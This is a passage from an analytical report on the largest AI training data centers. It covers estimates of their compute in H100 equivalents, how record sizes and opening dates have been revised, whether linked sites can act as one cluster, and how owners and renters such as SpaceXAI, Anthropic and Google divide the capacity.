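| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 676 | 770,000 | 1,139 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 | 769,000 | 1,209 |

The chips belong to SpaceXAI, Oracle, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft respectively, though other developers use much of the capacity.

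New Carlisle is second by power but third by computing because Amazon's Trainium2 does less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's recent chips. With as much computing per megawatt as Abilene, New Carlisle would have about 1.28 million H100e and would overtake it. The efficiency gap is already narrowing, as New Carlisle's two newest buildings have about 1,040 H100e per megawatt, the same ratio the researchers project for future buildings with Trainium3 chips.

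The four sites with Nvidia chips differ much less, partly because the B300 uses more power than the B200 for the same 8-bit speed. At Colossus 2, 110,000 chips of either type come to 278,000 H100e, but the B300s need about 251 MW and the B200s 239 MW. Prometheus, which Epoch's researchers think uses B300s, has the lowest ratio of the four.

The gap of 1,000 H100e between Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta is too small to show which is larger, since the margin of error in each figure is more than a hundred times the gap. For sites of this size, Epoch AI expects the true computing capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 of the estimate 80% of the time. Within that range, Abilene could be larger than Colossus 2, because Abilene could be as high as 1.32 million H100e and Colossus 2 as low as 1.13 million, although the company filing makes so large an error at Colossus 2 less likely. A count of organizations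 depends less on the order of the sites than on whether each one meets the requirement. If the estimates were 1.3 times too high, all five sites would still be above 480,000 H100e, provided that the buildings counted as open are in fact open.

### How the record has changed hands

In June 2026 Epoch AI published a series of the largest sites since August 2024. It labeled the first nine rows below as observed, and the other five are projections. The last column compares them with the site records from later in the year.

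| Date | Site | H100e | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 | |
| Sep 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | |
| Feb 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | |
| Jun 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | |
| Oct 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | Revised to 388,000 |
| Dec 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | |
| Feb 2026 | Prometheus | 490,000 | Revised to 419,000 |
| Mar 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | |
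| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 | Revised to 419,000 |
| *Jun 2026* | *New Carlisle* | *820,000* | Now dated October 2026 |
| *Jul 2026* | *Colossus 2* | *1,100,000* | Now dated June 2026 |
| *Oct 2027* | *Goodnight* | *2,000,000* | |
| *Nov 2027* | *QTS Cedar Rapids* | *3,500,000* | |
| *Jan 2028* | *Meta Hyperion* | *3,700,000* | |

The revisions remove Meta from the list of record holders because Meta's Prometheus, at 419,000 H100e, was never larger than New Carlisle. New Carlisle therefore kept the record from December 2025 until Colossus 2 took it in June 2026. So "observed" in this series means only that the estimated opening date had passed, not that anyone had seen the chips running.

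The researchers estimated a seven-month doubling time by fitting a line to the observed records, and that estimate still holds after these corrections. Going from Colossus 1's 100,000 in September 2024 to Colossus 2's 1.475 million in November 2026 takes just under four doublings in 27 months, which is the same rate and doesn't depend on Meta's figures. When the researchers varied the data at random within its likely errors, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold growth a year, or a doubling every five to ten months. Pilz and colleagues had found a doubling time of nine months for the leading systems between 2019 and 2025.

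Growth in the size of the largest cluster may now pause. The June analysis projected that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, after which the record size would return to its earlier trend. That return depends on unfinished projects.

### Announced chips and missed dates

Announced capacity can far exceed what is operating, as it did at xAI's Colossus 2. In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that the site had reached 1 GW. *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, published by 3DTested, reported that a satellite image from Epoch's researchers showed only about 350 MW of cooling. Epoch lists 239 MW of IT power operating at the site that month, and doesn't list 946 MW until June.

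央广网's *马斯克放下豪言* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a more detailed count from Musk on September 24, with 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s in place at Colossus 2. Three more batches of 220,000 chips were due to start the following week, in November and, with luck, at the end of December. At 2.5 H100e per chip, the 550,000 in place came to about 1.39 million H100e. If the next two batches had started on time, the site would have had 990,000 chips, or 2.5 million H100e, by the end of November. Epoch estimates 1.475 million H100e, or about 584,000 chips, for November 30.

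Power estimates can help check such claims. According to the S-1 figures, each chip needs a little over 2 kW of IT power, so 990,000 chips would need about 2.2 GW. Epoch's November estimate for the site is 1.25 GW, rising to 1.5 GW in its projection for early 2027. Some of the chips may well have been in the building without enough electricity to run them. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reported that the company was building a 1.2 GW power plant to bring its systems fully online.

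The same headline gave a total of nearly 1.44 million chips. If every planned batch arrives, Colossus 2 will account for 1.21 million. The other 230,000 or so are presumably at the older Colossus 1, where many of the chips are slower. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts that site's capacity at 276,000 H100e. Multiplying all 1.44 million chips by 2.5 would give Colossus 1 about twice that capacity.

Opening dates slip even when nobody exaggerates. The June series projected that Prometheus would reach 840,000 H100e in late August 2026 and 1.0 million by October 1, but the drone video showed about 536,000 at the end of August. The same series projected that QTS Cedar Rapids, in Iowa, would reach 990,000 by mid-November, which would have made it the third largest site in the world, but two weeks after that date it wasn't in the top five.

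Even the 770,000 H100e listed for Prometheus on November 30 is partly a forecast. Epoch AI takes a site's current figure from the latest milestone whose date has passed, and many milestones are estimates entered in advance. The researchers had estimated that the last 234,000 H100e at Prometheus would be added on November 30 because, according to documents, two power plants would be ready in late 2026. Their latest image of the site was three months old.

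The totals for Abilene and New Carlisle also include buildings whose opening dates are estimates. On September 10 Oracle said it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, equal to 764,000 H100e. The November 1 date for the last two is based on the pace of earlier construction. At New Carlisle, the October date for the last two buildings comes from a rule of thumb, and the latest satellite image is from June. Without these estimated steps, Abilene would have 764,000 H100e, New Carlisle 686,000 and Prometheus 536,000. Fairwater Atlanta would move from fifth place to second, and Prometheus would exceed the 480,000 requirement by only about 12%. Readers can spot such cases by comparing the dates of the latest image and the latest milestone, and by checking whether the milestone cites an observation or a typical construction time.

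Epoch's researchers correct their records when better evidence appears. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* counted four of Abilene's buildings as open, with about 500,000 H100e. On April 22, 2026, the researchers cut the count to two buildings after Oracle indicated that only 200 MW was operating, as Epoch AI's *Changelog* records. Earlier that month, they reduced Prometheus's planned size from 1.2 million H100e to 1.0 million after an industry expert told them that some of the buildings they had attributed to it weren't part of its AI computing.

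Errors in estimates of cluster size aren't all in one direction. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100e. A year later, Epoch AI estimated the site at 1.475 million.

### What peak speed leaves out

Even a perfect chip count would give only a site's peak speed, and satellite images don't show how much of that speed a training run reaches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run reached 40% of peak at Prometheus and 35% at New Carlisle. Prometheus would then do the work of 308,000 H100s running at full speed and New Carlisle the work of 286,000, which reverses their order in the table. This problem most affects comparisons between New Carlisle and the other four sites, because New Carlisle's chips come from a different designer.

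Electrical capacity has a similar limitation. Epoch AI estimates that average power use at these sites is typically 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance.

### How much the database misses

At the end of November 2026, the database covered 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other overheads. (Its table of individual records listed 96 sites.) The five largest had 28% of the IT power, and the rest averaged about 120 MW each.

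Epoch's researchers look for the largest sites first, so they have found a larger share of the world's AI computing than the 10–20% that Pilz and colleagues reached with five times as many entries. They estimate this share by comparing the computing they have found with the number of chips sold. In March 2026 they had located 5.2 million operating H100e out of 20.2 million sold through 2025, or 26%. By December 3 their estimate had risen to 46%, but it is so uncertain that the true share could be a third or three quarters.

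Much of the missing computing could be in data centers below 100 MW, which are harder to find and attract less news coverage. Giant sites probably don't account for it, since Epoch AI thinks few undiscovered sites are larger than the ones it knows. It may still have missed a large one outside the US, especially in China.

How much the database's gaps matter depends on the compute requirement. At about 1,200 H100e per megawatt, a site with 480,000 H100e needs some 400 MW, which is hard to hide from satellites, permit offices and local newspapers. A site with 32,000 H100e needs only about 27 MW, far below the threshold the database usually applies, so an organization could have enough chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP and still not appear in it. The database is therefore good evidence about who has a cluster big enough for the next generation of models, but it gives only a minimum for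 the number of organizations that meet the lower requirement.

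## Deciding whether linked sites count as one cluster

Epoch AI's rankings count sites, whose buildings might not share a network. An analyst could instead count networked clusters, which are often smaller than sites, or fleets (all the AI chips a company owns, across every location), which are much larger.

The choice matters most for Google. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned more AI computing than any other company at the end of 2025. It had around 5 million H100e, almost 4 million of them from its own TPUs, while the largest single site at that time, New Carlisle, had about 470,000. Google's total was roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing. Yet Google comes sixth at best if we rank owners by their largest site in November 2026, because the five largest sites had five different owners, none of them Google.

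Both rankings are misleading about what Google could train. The ranking by site doesn't account for the possibility that Google can train one model across several sites. The ranking by fleet includes chips Google rents out or uses for other products, and Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of the total. A better measure would be the number of chips Google can use for one training run, which depends on the data those chips have to send each other.

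### What distant chips have to exchange

The simplest way to spread a training run over several data centers is data parallelism. Each data center keeps its own copy of the model and processes a share of each batch of data. From that share it computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the adjustment to each parameter. The data centers combine their gradients, make the same adjustment to every copy, and start the next batch. They therefore exchange roughly one number per parameter per batch.

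Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through a hypothetical run about 100 times the size of Grok 4's. It would use 23 data centers in the eastern US, joined by 4,800 km of fiber, to train a model with 72 trillion parameters. The time for each exchange is roughly

> exchange time = (parameters × bits per number) ÷ bandwidth + fiber length × 5 microseconds per km

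With 16-bit numbers and a bandwidth of 6 petabits (6 × 10^15 bits) per second, sending the data takes 192 milliseconds. The signal's travel time adds 24 milliseconds, for a total of about 0.22 seconds.

Whether that is fast enough depends on how long the chips spend on each batch. Developers can't keep making batches larger, because beyond a certain size the extra data improves each adjustment very little. Epoch AI extrapolates a limit of about 1.1 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) per batch. The training data comes to 2,000 trillion tokens, or 1.8 million batches, so a 100-day run has 4.8 seconds for each. Even if every chip sat idle during the exchanges, the run would take less than 5% longer. A larger cluster would process each batch faster, so it would need a faster network to keep the delay below 5%.

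Bandwidth is a much tighter constraint here than distance. Over a 10-gigabit business internet connection, data centers could exchange gradients within a second only for models of up to about 560 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Each pair of neighboring data centers would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. But anyone who can afford the chips can afford this much bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, which would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers.

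Smaller models need much less bandwidth. By the same formula, two sites 1,100 km apart training a 2-trillion-parameter model could complete each exchange in a quarter of a second over a connection of about 130 terabits per second. Signals would take under 6 milliseconds to travel between the sites. Epoch AI also reports that Nvidia tested a similar strategy with a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

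Some of the communication in a training run can't be done over such distances. When a model is too large for one chip, developers also split individual calculations between chips, which then have to exchange results within each layer, many times per batch. A delay of a few milliseconds per exchange would leave the chips mostly idle, so developers keep this work inside small groups of chips with very fast links and use the long-distance network for gradients.

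Size creates a separate problem, because one failed or slow chip can hold up all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, addresses this by dividing the chips into groups that train separately. Each group sends pieces of its model to a central program, which combines the pieces from whichever groups have sent them and returns the result. If one group stops, the other groups don't have to wait for it. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, a single synchronized group did 40% of its potential useful work, while 16 separate groups did 86%.

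The method also greatly reduces the bandwidth needed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test that trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2–5 gigabits per second. Exchanging the model's full gradients at 5 gigabits per second would take about 38 seconds per batch, which would have made ordinary data parallelism impractical. The researchers found about the same model quality as with ordinary training, but their real experiments used thousands of chips, not millions. If the method works equally well for frontier models, a company could use far more of its fleet for one run, and counting by site would make much less sense.

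### Sites that already work together

Google has the longest public record of training across sites. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, told the trade publication DCD that Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, at multiple sites and on multiple clusters within them, but he wouldn't say how many. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on a later generation, describes synchronized data-parallel training on several groups of 8,960 TPUs in multiple data centers.

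Hardware failures interrupted the Gemini 2.5 training run several times an hour. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run still made 93% of the progress it would have made without interruptions. This is strong evidence that several Google data centers can act as one cluster, but much weaker evidence that the whole fleet can, because Epoch AI describes the data centers in that run as nearby buildings.

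Microsoft has connected sites that are much farther apart. A dedicated fiber network joins its Fairwater site in Atlanta to the one in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire. Microsoft says it linked them because large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space available at any one facility. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes each Fairwater site as a single cluster, on a network that can hold hundreds of thousands of chips.

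The network also lets Microsoft assign separate jobs to whichever site has room, which is far less demanding than synchronizing one run across both sites. Microsoft's article doesn't give the connection's bandwidth or name a model trained at both sites. Joint training looks like a real purpose of the network, but the article isn't evidence that it has happened.

Epoch AI lists Meta's Prometheus as a single site in its database, but describes it as a mix of tents, conventional data centers and colocation facilities (data centers where companies rent space) along the full length of a business park in New Albany, Ohio. In *Inside Prometheus* (2026), Meta engineers Lee, Bayani and colleagues write that hundreds of thousands of chips in these buildings work as a single machine. Meta used the first phase of the site to train its Muse Wonder models.

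Lee and colleagues also reported more than 85% productive time in pretraining. The runs averaged one interruption per 47,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every 28 minutes. So the case for counting Prometheus as one cluster is much stronger than its scattered layout suggests.

The connections inside this "single machine" are not uniform. *OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026) describes separate Meta networks for chips in the same rack, for racks in the same cluster, and for clusters at different sites. Meta (2026) gives the bandwidth between a pair of regions as, for example, 16–48 petabits per second, well above the 6 petabits per second in Epoch AI's hypothetical run. But if all the chips in one part of the cluster sent data over these top-level connections at once, they would typically send about 4.5 times what the connections can carry.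 Meta's engineers therefore have to choose which data to send between buildings.

The cluster may also extend beyond what Epoch AI counts as the site. Lee and colleagues expect roughly a million chips at full scale, or about 2.5 million H100e at 2.5 H100e per chip, but Epoch AI projects only 1.164 million H100e for the third quarter of 2028. *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* reports that Prometheus also incorporates colocation and cloud capacity elsewhere in the region, which might explain part of the gap. Meta may also be planning to add chips after 2028. Either way, an analyst shouldn't assume that a cluster's name covers the same chips in a company's statements as in a database.

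### Why reinforcement learning tolerates distance

During pretraining, all the chips contribute to every update of the model. Generating answers for reinforcement learning is much easier to divide between sites, because each copy of the model works on its own problems without waiting for the others.

An answer of 10,000 tokens takes only 40 kilobytes at four bytes per token. The developer also has to send each site an updated model from time to time. A model with 2 trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes 16 seconds to send over a connection of one terabit per second. That delay would slow pretraining severely if it came after every batch, but it matters little if the copies then generate answers for several minutes.

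The developer can't wait too long between updates, because copies that fall too far behind produce the answers an older model would give, which are less useful for training the current one. The chips that adjust the model still have to synchronize with one another, but they can sit at one site while most of the text generation happens elsewhere.

Counting each site as a separate cluster becomes less appropriate as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training. Epoch AI expects much of the computing in a very large cluster to go to generating synthetic data and answers for reinforcement learning, and treats its pure pretraining run as a worst case. A company with one large site and ten medium ones could use all eleven for that work.

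### Chips on one site that don't suit one run

Counting by site can also overstate what an organization has, because the fastest links join chips in groups of very different sizes, and a model spread over many groups generates text slowly. The H100e figures below use peak 8-bit speed.

| System | Chips in a group | H100e | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 8 | 0.64 TB |
| GB200 racks | 72 | 180 | 14 TB |
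| Google TPU v5p pod | 8,960 | 2,100 | 850 TB |
| Google Ironwood pod | 9,216 | 21,500 | 1,770 TB |

A model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 8 bits per parameter. It would need at least four H100 servers, with slower connections between servers than within them, but it fits easily in a group of 72 GB200s. Meta builds each such group from two racks of 36. In Microsoft's Fairwater design, chips exchange data at 1.8 terabytes per second within a rack and 0.1 terabytes per second between racks. Even if the higher figure adds both directions, as some chipmakers' figures do, the links inside the rack are still nine times as fast.

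A TPU pod is hundreds of times larger than needed to hold such a model, but no single pod is large enough for a frontier run. A run would take two Ironwood pods at the lower requirement of 32,000 H100s and 23 at the upper requirement of 480,000. It therefore makes no sense to require a cluster to be a single group with the fastest links. Linked groups should be judged by whether each can hold the model and whether the network between them can carry the gradients.

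Epoch AI considers the H100e conversion most accurate for training, which depends mainly on arithmetic speed. It is less reliable for generating text, where memory and the links between chips often matter more. A site with 100,000 H100s in groups of eight has the same H100e as one with 40,000 GB200s in groups of 72, but the second would probably be much better for reinforcement learning with a large model.

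Owners may also design parts of a site for different jobs. Elon Musk has said that SpaceXAI configured some buildings at Colossus 2 for training and another for inference. If so, the site's total of 1.475 million H100e overstates what one pretraining run could use. The site would still qualify, since even a third of that total exceeds 480,000. The inference building may well also help develop models by generating answers during reinforcement learning.

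An owner can also change what a site is for. Meta emptied five data centers that had been running its ordinary services and turned them into one cluster of 129,000 H100s within months (Meta, 2025). A building unsuitable for training today could be part of a training cluster by the next large run if the owner is willing to move other work out and replace the equipment.

### A rule for choosing the unit

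For a pretraining requirement, linked sites should count as one cluster if a developer has already trained a model across them. They should also count if the developer can use all of them for one run and the connection is fast enough that exchanging gradients adds no more than about 5% to the training time. If neither condition is known to hold, only the largest site should count, minus any buildings that can't join the run. The 5% is Epoch AI's planning target, so a developer in a hurry might accept more.

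For reinforcement learning, it is reasonable to count more distant sites too if their groups of chips can hold the model. A company's whole fleet is useful mainly as an upper bound. If the fleet is below the requirement, the company can't meet it with its own chips, but a large fleet doesn't show that the company can use those chips together.

Whether linked sites count as one cluster will often make no difference to who qualifies, because each of the five largest sites meets even the upper requirement of 480,000 H100e alone, if Epoch AI's November estimates are right. The important exception is Google, whose largest known site has less than Fairwater Atlanta's 769,000 H100e. The ranking doesn't show whether that site reaches 480,000. But the average site outside the top five has about 120 MW of IT power, enough for some 144,000 H100e with recent chips, so four such sites on a fast network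 would meet the requirement. Google was already training across sites with the first Gemini models, so leaving it out because no single site is large enough would almost certainly be a mistake.

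## Telling the owner of a cluster from its user

Google owns none of the five largest sites, but it rents chips from SpaceXAI, almost certainly at the largest of them, Colossus 2. Anthropic rents chips there too. All three companies build frontier models, so an analyst has to decide how much of Colossus 2 to credit to each.

### The parties behind one cluster

Several parties can call themselves the owner of the same cluster, and each has a different kind of power over it.

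| Party | Power over the cluster | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of the land and building | Can decline to renew the lease on the space | TeraWulf, at a campus in Kentucky |
| Chip owner | Can rent the chips to someone else when contracts allow | Oracle, at Stargate Abilene |
| Operator | Runs the facility from day to day | Anthropic's partners, at data centers it is leasing |
| User | Chooses what the chips train or run | OpenAI, at Stargate Abilene |
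| Lender or investment vehicle | May be able to claim the assets if payments stop | The lenders behind some of the TPUs Anthropic leases |

Financing is the hardest layer to see from outside. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, traced one example through the filings of four other companies. An investment vehicle, a company created to hold particular assets, bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle owes about $35 billion, of which the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Broadcom also leases equipment to Anthropic and lends it money for the rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the interest is added to the debt instead of coming due in cash.

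The vehicle legally owns those chips, but nobody would list it or its lenders as possible frontier developers. The lenders might end up with the chips if Anthropic stopped paying, but until then they have no say in what Anthropic trains.

Epoch AI assigns ownership without strict legal or financial criteria because it wants to describe who controls the computing. If a technology company owns a data center jointly with outside investors, Epoch AI may credit the whole site to the technology company. Some of xAI's data centers are jointly owned in this way, and Meta's planned Hyperion site will be too. But if an AI developer rents from a cloud company, Epoch AI credits the cloud company. Anthropic's leased TPUs don't fit either rule neatly, since their owner is a financing arrangement and not a cloud company with other customers.

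Financing can also affect who controls a cluster later, because the chips a company owns may be collateral for its debts. A developer that runs out of money could then lose its cluster. But the chip owner and the user matter far more than the lender when counting who can train a model in the next year.

### The five largest sites, counted both ways

Epoch AI listed these owners and users in its site records of June 2026.

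| Site | Chip owner | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |

The entry for Colossus 2 is out of date. Gerut (2026) reports in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that SpaceX has acquired Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, so Cursor is no longer a separate user. The entry also omits two users, Reflection and Google. Asianet Newsable reports that Reflection, an AI startup, has rented Nvidia GB300 chips in the Colossus complex since July, and Fortune (2026) describes the capacity Google rents as part of the same complex. Anthropic has all of Colossus 1, so both tenants' chips are presumably at Colossus 2.

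With those corrections, the five sites have five owners and seven users. Oracle and Amazon are only owners, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Reflection are only users, and SpaceXAI, Meta and Microsoft are both. A list of owners therefore leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers.

A company on the users' list can't necessarily use a frontier-sized cluster. Reflection pays $150 million a month, while Google pays $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips. At Google's price per chip, Reflection would have the use of about 18,000 chips, or 45,000 H100e. That would meet the lower requirement of 32,000 H100s but be less than a tenth of the upper one. This is a rough guess, because Reflection may be paying a different price.

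The records of users can mislead in two other ways. They list the current tenant even for past dates, so Anthropic appears as the user of Colossus 1 in September 2024, about 20 months before it rented the site. The listed user may also be renting the chips to others. Epoch AI lists Microsoft as the user of Helios, a CoreWeave site, but Microsoft resells some of the computing it rents from companies like CoreWeave to its own cloud customers.

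### Who owns most of the world's AI chips

The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Meta alone owned roughly a tenth of the world total. The 29% owned by others includes the share of all the Chinese owners, xAI, and newer cloud companies that specialize in AI. The largest of these cloud companies, CoreWeave, probably owned more computing than xAI at the time.

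Companies, rather than governments, seem to own most of the chips sold as "sovereign AI", Nvidia's term for purchases that governments outside the US support or arrange. These purchases made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, in data centers with a combined capacity of 1.9 GW. OpenAI rented nearly all of this, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. In the June 2026 site records, OpenAI uses or plans to use 12 sites and owns none. Microsoft, Oracle, SoftBank and the Emirati company G42 own the chips at those sites. Anthropic uses six sites, whose owners are Amazon, SpaceXAI and a smaller cloud company, Fluidstack.

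Some chips run a developer's models but aren't controlled by that developer. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud. Epoch AI estimates that including the chips Microsoft uses for this would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%. OpenAI gets a share of the revenue, but it can't use those chips for a training run, so a capacity-based count should assign them to Microsoft.

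The hyperscalers' share is therefore a poor measure of how many companies can train a frontier model. Oracle uses its AI chips mainly to serve cloud customers. Microsoft and Amazon have their own AI labs, but Epoch AI considers those labs much less advanced than Google's and Meta's. But the high share means that a newcomer looking for a very large cluster has few companies to rent from, most of which have their own models to train.

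### Whether OpenAI or Anthropic has begun to own chips

In early 2026 both companies were reportedly interested in investing in their own computing, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs that year. The IPO prospectus that Anthropic filed in October suggests that it has mostly leased instead. According to the filing, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by June 30 it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

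Even if Anthropic had spent the entire $482 million on servers and networking, it would not own a frontier cluster. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $26 billion per gigawatt, the money would pay for about 19 MW, or about 22,000 H100e at the density of recent Nvidia sites. That is less than the lower requirement.

Anthropic is nevertheless getting closer to ownership. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes Anthropic Direct, a program the company created to depend less on cloud suppliers that compete with it. Partners find the land, power and buildings and manage the data centers, and Anthropic leases the computing. Its rent totals $125.2 billion over five years.

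A five-year lease probably covers most of the period in which a chip is useful for frontier training. The H100s that led in 2024 were already well behind by 2026. If Anthropic has sole use of its leased chips for five years, their legal ownership matters little to a count of capacity. An analyst who counts only the chips Anthropic legally owns would miss most of the computing capacity it is adding.

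There is less evidence about what OpenAI owns. The site records still list someone else as the owner of the chips at its largest projects, including the Stargate sites that were under construction in June. OpenAI may own some chips in smaller facilities, but probably not enough to change the count.

### How Anthropic came to rent Colossus 1

xAI built Colossus 1 in 2024 and owned most of the computing it used, which was unusual for a company whose main business was AI models. By May 2026 it was part of SpaceX and was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2. It then had capacity to rent out.

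On May 6 Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing at Colossus 1, more than 220,000 Nvidia chips running on over 300 MW. The announcement gave no price or end date, but SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), gave both two weeks later. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for chips at both Colossus sites, with a reduced fee in May and June. Either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

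Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the deal's value over three years, but the firm commitment was far smaller because the deal could be ended early with notice. Elon Musk described it on X as a 180-day lease with a 90-day notice period, and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' later filings. According to SpaceX's final prospectus, in June, the deal covered about 325,000 chips and neither side could give notice in the first three months.

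By October the two companies had expanded the deal. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029. Payments are to reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Neither side can cancel the agreements during their initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. After that, either can leave on 90 days' notice.

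SpaceX signed a similar contract with Google in June. Asianet Newsable, which gives the fullest account of the terms, reports that Google pays $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, from October 2026 through June 2029. If SpaceX had not delivered all the chips by September 30, Google could have left after a one-month grace period or accepted fewer chips for a lower fee.

| Contract | Monthly fee in full | Runs to | Earliest end if either side gives notice |
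|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | $1.25 billion | May 2029 | Early November 2026 |
| Anthropic, October terms | $3.1 billion | 2029 | Early April and late May 2027 |
| Google | $920 million | June 2029 | End of March 2027 |

The two tenants seem to have different plans. According to 金融界's *据悉Anthropic与SpaceX算力合同不延长 月租将上调至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic executives indicated at a meeting with analysts that the rental would not continue beyond the middle of 2027. Musk replied that he would be happy to take all the computing back. The report is secondhand, but mid-2027 is consistent with the end of May, when the second agreement could first end. Six months at the full rate, from December through May, would cost about $19 billion, a small part of the $120.5 billion maximum. Google wants more of SpaceX's computing, if Musk's account is right. Kowalski's *Musk Says Google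 Wants More SpaceX Compute* (2026) notes that Google can also leave in 2027.

### How much of Colossus 2 its owner has left

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had about 584,000 chips at the end of November. The contracts allow a rough guess at how many of them SpaceXAI can use itself.

Under the June terms, Anthropic had about 325,000 chips, about 220,000 of them at Colossus 1. The other 105,000 would have been at Colossus 2. The October terms added $1.85 billion to the monthly fee, enough to rent about 221,000 more chips at the price Google pays, about $8,400 per chip per month. That is almost exactly the size of one of the 220,000-chip batches that Musk had said were coming to Colossus 2.

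| User | Chips at Colossus 2 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 326,000 |
| Google | 110,000 |
| Reflection | 18,000 |
| SpaceXAI (the remainder) | 130,000 |

On these figures, SpaceXAI would keep less than a quarter of the site's capacity. The 130,000 chips it would keep equal about 325,000 H100e, which meets the lower requirement but not the upper one of 480,000. Counting by owner would attribute the full 1.475 million H100e to SpaceXAI.

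This calculation could be wrong by a lot. It assumes that Anthropic's new chips cost as much as Google's and that SpaceXAI had already delivered them all, though delivery was due to finish in December. SpaceXAI could still use any chips it had not handed over. The site may also have more chips than Epoch AI estimates. If the 990,000 in Musk's schedule were running, SpaceXAI would keep about 536,000, or 1.3 million H100e, and would easily meet the upper requirement. So it is uncertain whether the owner of the world's largest site currently has enough of it for the next generation of models.

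### When rented computing amounts to control

Renting chips can be as good as owning them for training a frontier model. Whether it is depends mostly on the rental contract.

Colossus 1 is the clearest case of exclusive use, since Anthropic rents the whole site, including the network between the chips. A customer of an ordinary cloud service may use just as many chips on average but never have them all at once in one cluster. Users can share a site and still have exclusive use of their chips if each has a fixed, connected group. At Fairwater Atlanta, which OpenAI and Microsoft both use, OpenAI's access should be measured by how many of the site's 769,000 H100e it could use for one run.

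A tenant's right to change how it uses a cluster matters more than its current use. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Anthropic meant to use the Colossus chips primarily for inference, to serve its subscribers. Anthropic has software that distributes its work among Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips at different suppliers. Renting inference capacity in Memphis could therefore free chips for training in Indiana, even if Anthropic never trained a model at Colossus. The Next Web reports that Google gave a similar reason for its own rental, calling it bridge capacity for surging demand for Gemini Enterprise.

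Under the SpaceX contracts, the owner can take the chips back on 90 days' notice, which is about as long as a frontier training run takes. A tenant that had just started a run when notice arrived could barely finish it and would then have no cluster for the next one.

Anthropic's next large run is a useful test. After the delay, it can start in mid-February 2027 at the earliest, so a ninety-day run would last until at least mid-May. If it starts then, one of the SpaceX agreements could end partway through the run, in early April, and the other about two weeks after it, in late May. Using the chips in the agreement that could end in April would be a real risk for Anthropic. Its contracts with other suppliers are much longer (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*).

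| Supplier | Spending commitment | Runs to | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Serious breach that Microsoft fails to remedy |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
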